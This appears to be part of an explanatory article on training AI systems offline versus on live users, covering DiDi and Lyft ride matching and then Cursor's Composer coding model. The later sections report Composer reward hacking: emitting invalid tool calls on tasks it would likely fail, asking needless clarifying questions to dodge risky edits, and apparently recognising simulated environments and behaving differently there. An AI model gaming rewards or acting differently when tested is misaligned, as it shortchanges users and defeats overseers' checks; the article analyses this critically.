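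Lyft's system learns its driver values entirely on the live system, with an update much like V1D3's. In month-long trials across its cities in 2021, the number of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13 per cent and passengers' cancellations fell by 3 per cent. Lyft estimates the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The values also adapted as intended. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, they rose above the previous week's values, and they came back down a few days later.

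### GenMatch goes back to the logs

DiDi's more recent work moves away from live value learning. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes the company's current system as a chain of three steps. Models predict whether the driver will accept and whether either side will cancel, a hand-written formula turns the predictions into scores, and an algorithm matches drivers with riders. Engineers improve each step separately, so a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better match.

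GenMatch replaces the chain with one network that receives the whole batch of drivers and requests. It picks one pair, removes every other pair that involves the same driver or passenger, and repeats until no possible pair is left. It learns from logged batches to pick the pairs that ended in completed trips and to predict acceptances and cancellations. This is supervised learning without a live stage. An estimate of future value can still be an input, but the focus is now on which matches people will agree to, rather than on where drivers should be later.

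In a 14-day live trial in three cities, the share of requests completed rose by 3.9 per cent and the total value of rides by 3.0 per cent. Drivers were 14 per cent more likely to accept an offer, and passengers cancelled 7.6 per cent less often after a driver had accepted. The trial switched between the two systems every hour. In Lyft's experience, an hour is too short for the effects on drivers' positions to settle, although this matters less for a system that concentrates on the current batch.

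In simulation, RLW and V1D3 both completed 0.5 to 1.1 per cent fewer requests than DiDi's current system, which is a stronger baseline than the simple rules they had outperformed earlier. DiDi's simulator again gave a poor estimate of the size of a gain, this time too low. In the one city with both kinds of test, GenMatch raised completions by 1.2 per cent in simulation and 5.4 per cent live.

Supervised predictions from representative data did very well here, as they did with Fugu on Puffer. But the logs contain results only for the pairs the old system proposed, and training treats every other pair as worse than the completed trips, even pairs that would have gone better.

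### A coding assistant that learns from its users

Cursor makes a programming tool whose assistant, Composer, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Composer's training has both stages. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the offline stage, in which the model works on programming tasks in virtual machines that have the same tools as the real product and connect to a copy of Cursor's servers. The model attempts each task several times and receives a reward for code that is correct, concise and well built.

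This simulation can be very accurate because programming languages have exact rules, as Lee points out in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026), but it doesn't include the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". Another model could play the user, but its mistakes would add a new source of error.

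In the live stage, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from people's sessions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It adjusts the model's weights, tests the result on a set of programming tasks and releases it if nothing has got much worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and keep the data almost entirely on-policy. Each update needs a great many sessions because the rewards are so noisy.

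Training in simulation has to come before training on live users. Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs part of the training infrastructure, explain why in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the task is fairly easy, so a failure is much more informative than a success. A live user provides only one attempt, so a good response might just mean that the task was easy. A failed attempt in simulation wastes only computing time, while a failed live one frustrates a customer. And if the model isn't already good, nobody will use it, and there will be no feedback to learn from.

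Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live trial and reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The company's account omits the number of users, the length of the trial and the margin of error. The reward is also secret, so the first two measures may be close to what the model was trained to improve. A model that attempted only safe edits could have more of its edits kept without being more helpful.

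The account is undated and may no longer describe current practice. Composer 2 has come out since, and Mazi's *Composer 2.5 Enhances Coding Collaboration* (2026) covered a later version in June. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok in its menu of models.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training in which the model learned to avoid bad scores instead of doing better work.

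Composer acts through *tool calls*, commands in a fixed format for opening a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call because there seemed to be nothing worth learning from it. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose that a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer solves 20 per cent of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a broken call. Examples with broken calls are discarded, so they can't encourage such calls directly. But training makes genuine attempts at these tasks less likely, and since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, the others become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which earn −1, so a genuine attempt now has a higher average reward than a broken call even when its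 chance of success is small.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This behaviour was harder to spot because a good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing limited Composer's incentive to ask, and without intervention its rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

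With the same rewards, an edit that succeeds with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average and a question earns 0, so asking earns more whenever p is below 50 per cent, even if the request is clear. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable, but doesn't describe the changes. A small penalty for unnecessary questions might fix this. With a penalty of 0.4, asking would earn more than editing only when p is below 30 per cent.

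Training in simulation also produced odd habits. Composer 2 started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used no tools except the command line. Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nothing else reveals the problem, whereas real users want their work done and will complain. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition".

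That is true, but the argument depends entirely on the "if". A reward that captured exactly what users want could not be hacked in a simulator either. Complaints help only if users notice the problem, the system records their reaction, and that reaction lowers the model's reward.

Both of Cursor's cases failed this test. Users must have noticed the broken tool calls, but the system discarded those examples. Users could also see the needless questions, but the reward didn't count them. According to the account, Cursor caught the drop in editing through monitoring, not users' complaints. It was watching a number separate from the reward, which engineers can also do in a simulator.

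Users don't notice some faults. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if someone discovers a security hole three months later, the edit has already counted as a success because the user kept the code. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as assistants take on longer tasks, since users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help more with code that doesn't work than with working code that is unsafe.

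The argument does hold for cheating that depends on the simulator. If a model learns to pass a faulty automatic test, that trick won't help it with a user who needs a working program, just as a robot that learned to slide along simulated walls can't slide along real ones. Live learning is therefore good at removing tricks that users can detect, but it may also teach the model new tricks that escape their notice.

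### Models that recognise the simulator

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell when its environment is fake, a problem the robots in earlier examples did not have. He says the model then behaves differently from how it behaves in the real product, trying tricks that have earned it a higher reward in such environments. He doesn't say how often this happens or how Cursor established it.

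This gap would remain even if the simulator responded exactly as the live system does, because the model has learned one behaviour for the simulator and another for everything else. It can tell the two apart from a clue such as an unusual file name or a user who never replies.

Cursor tries to remove clues that would let a model distinguish simulation from live use. Its simulated machines run the same tools as the product, and the system that filters their internet traffic is designed to go unnoticed. This makes the simulation harder to detect, but a capable model may need only one remaining difference, and human users are difficult to simulate.

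Live training helps because the model learns in the setting where people use it. But Cursor still tests each new version on simulated tasks before release, and a model that recognised the tests could pass them and act differently afterwards. One check is to compare the same behaviour in the tests and in live use, such as how often Composer edits code in response to similar requests. This resembles replaying identical commands in a simulator and on a robot, except that here the policy itself could cause a mismatch.
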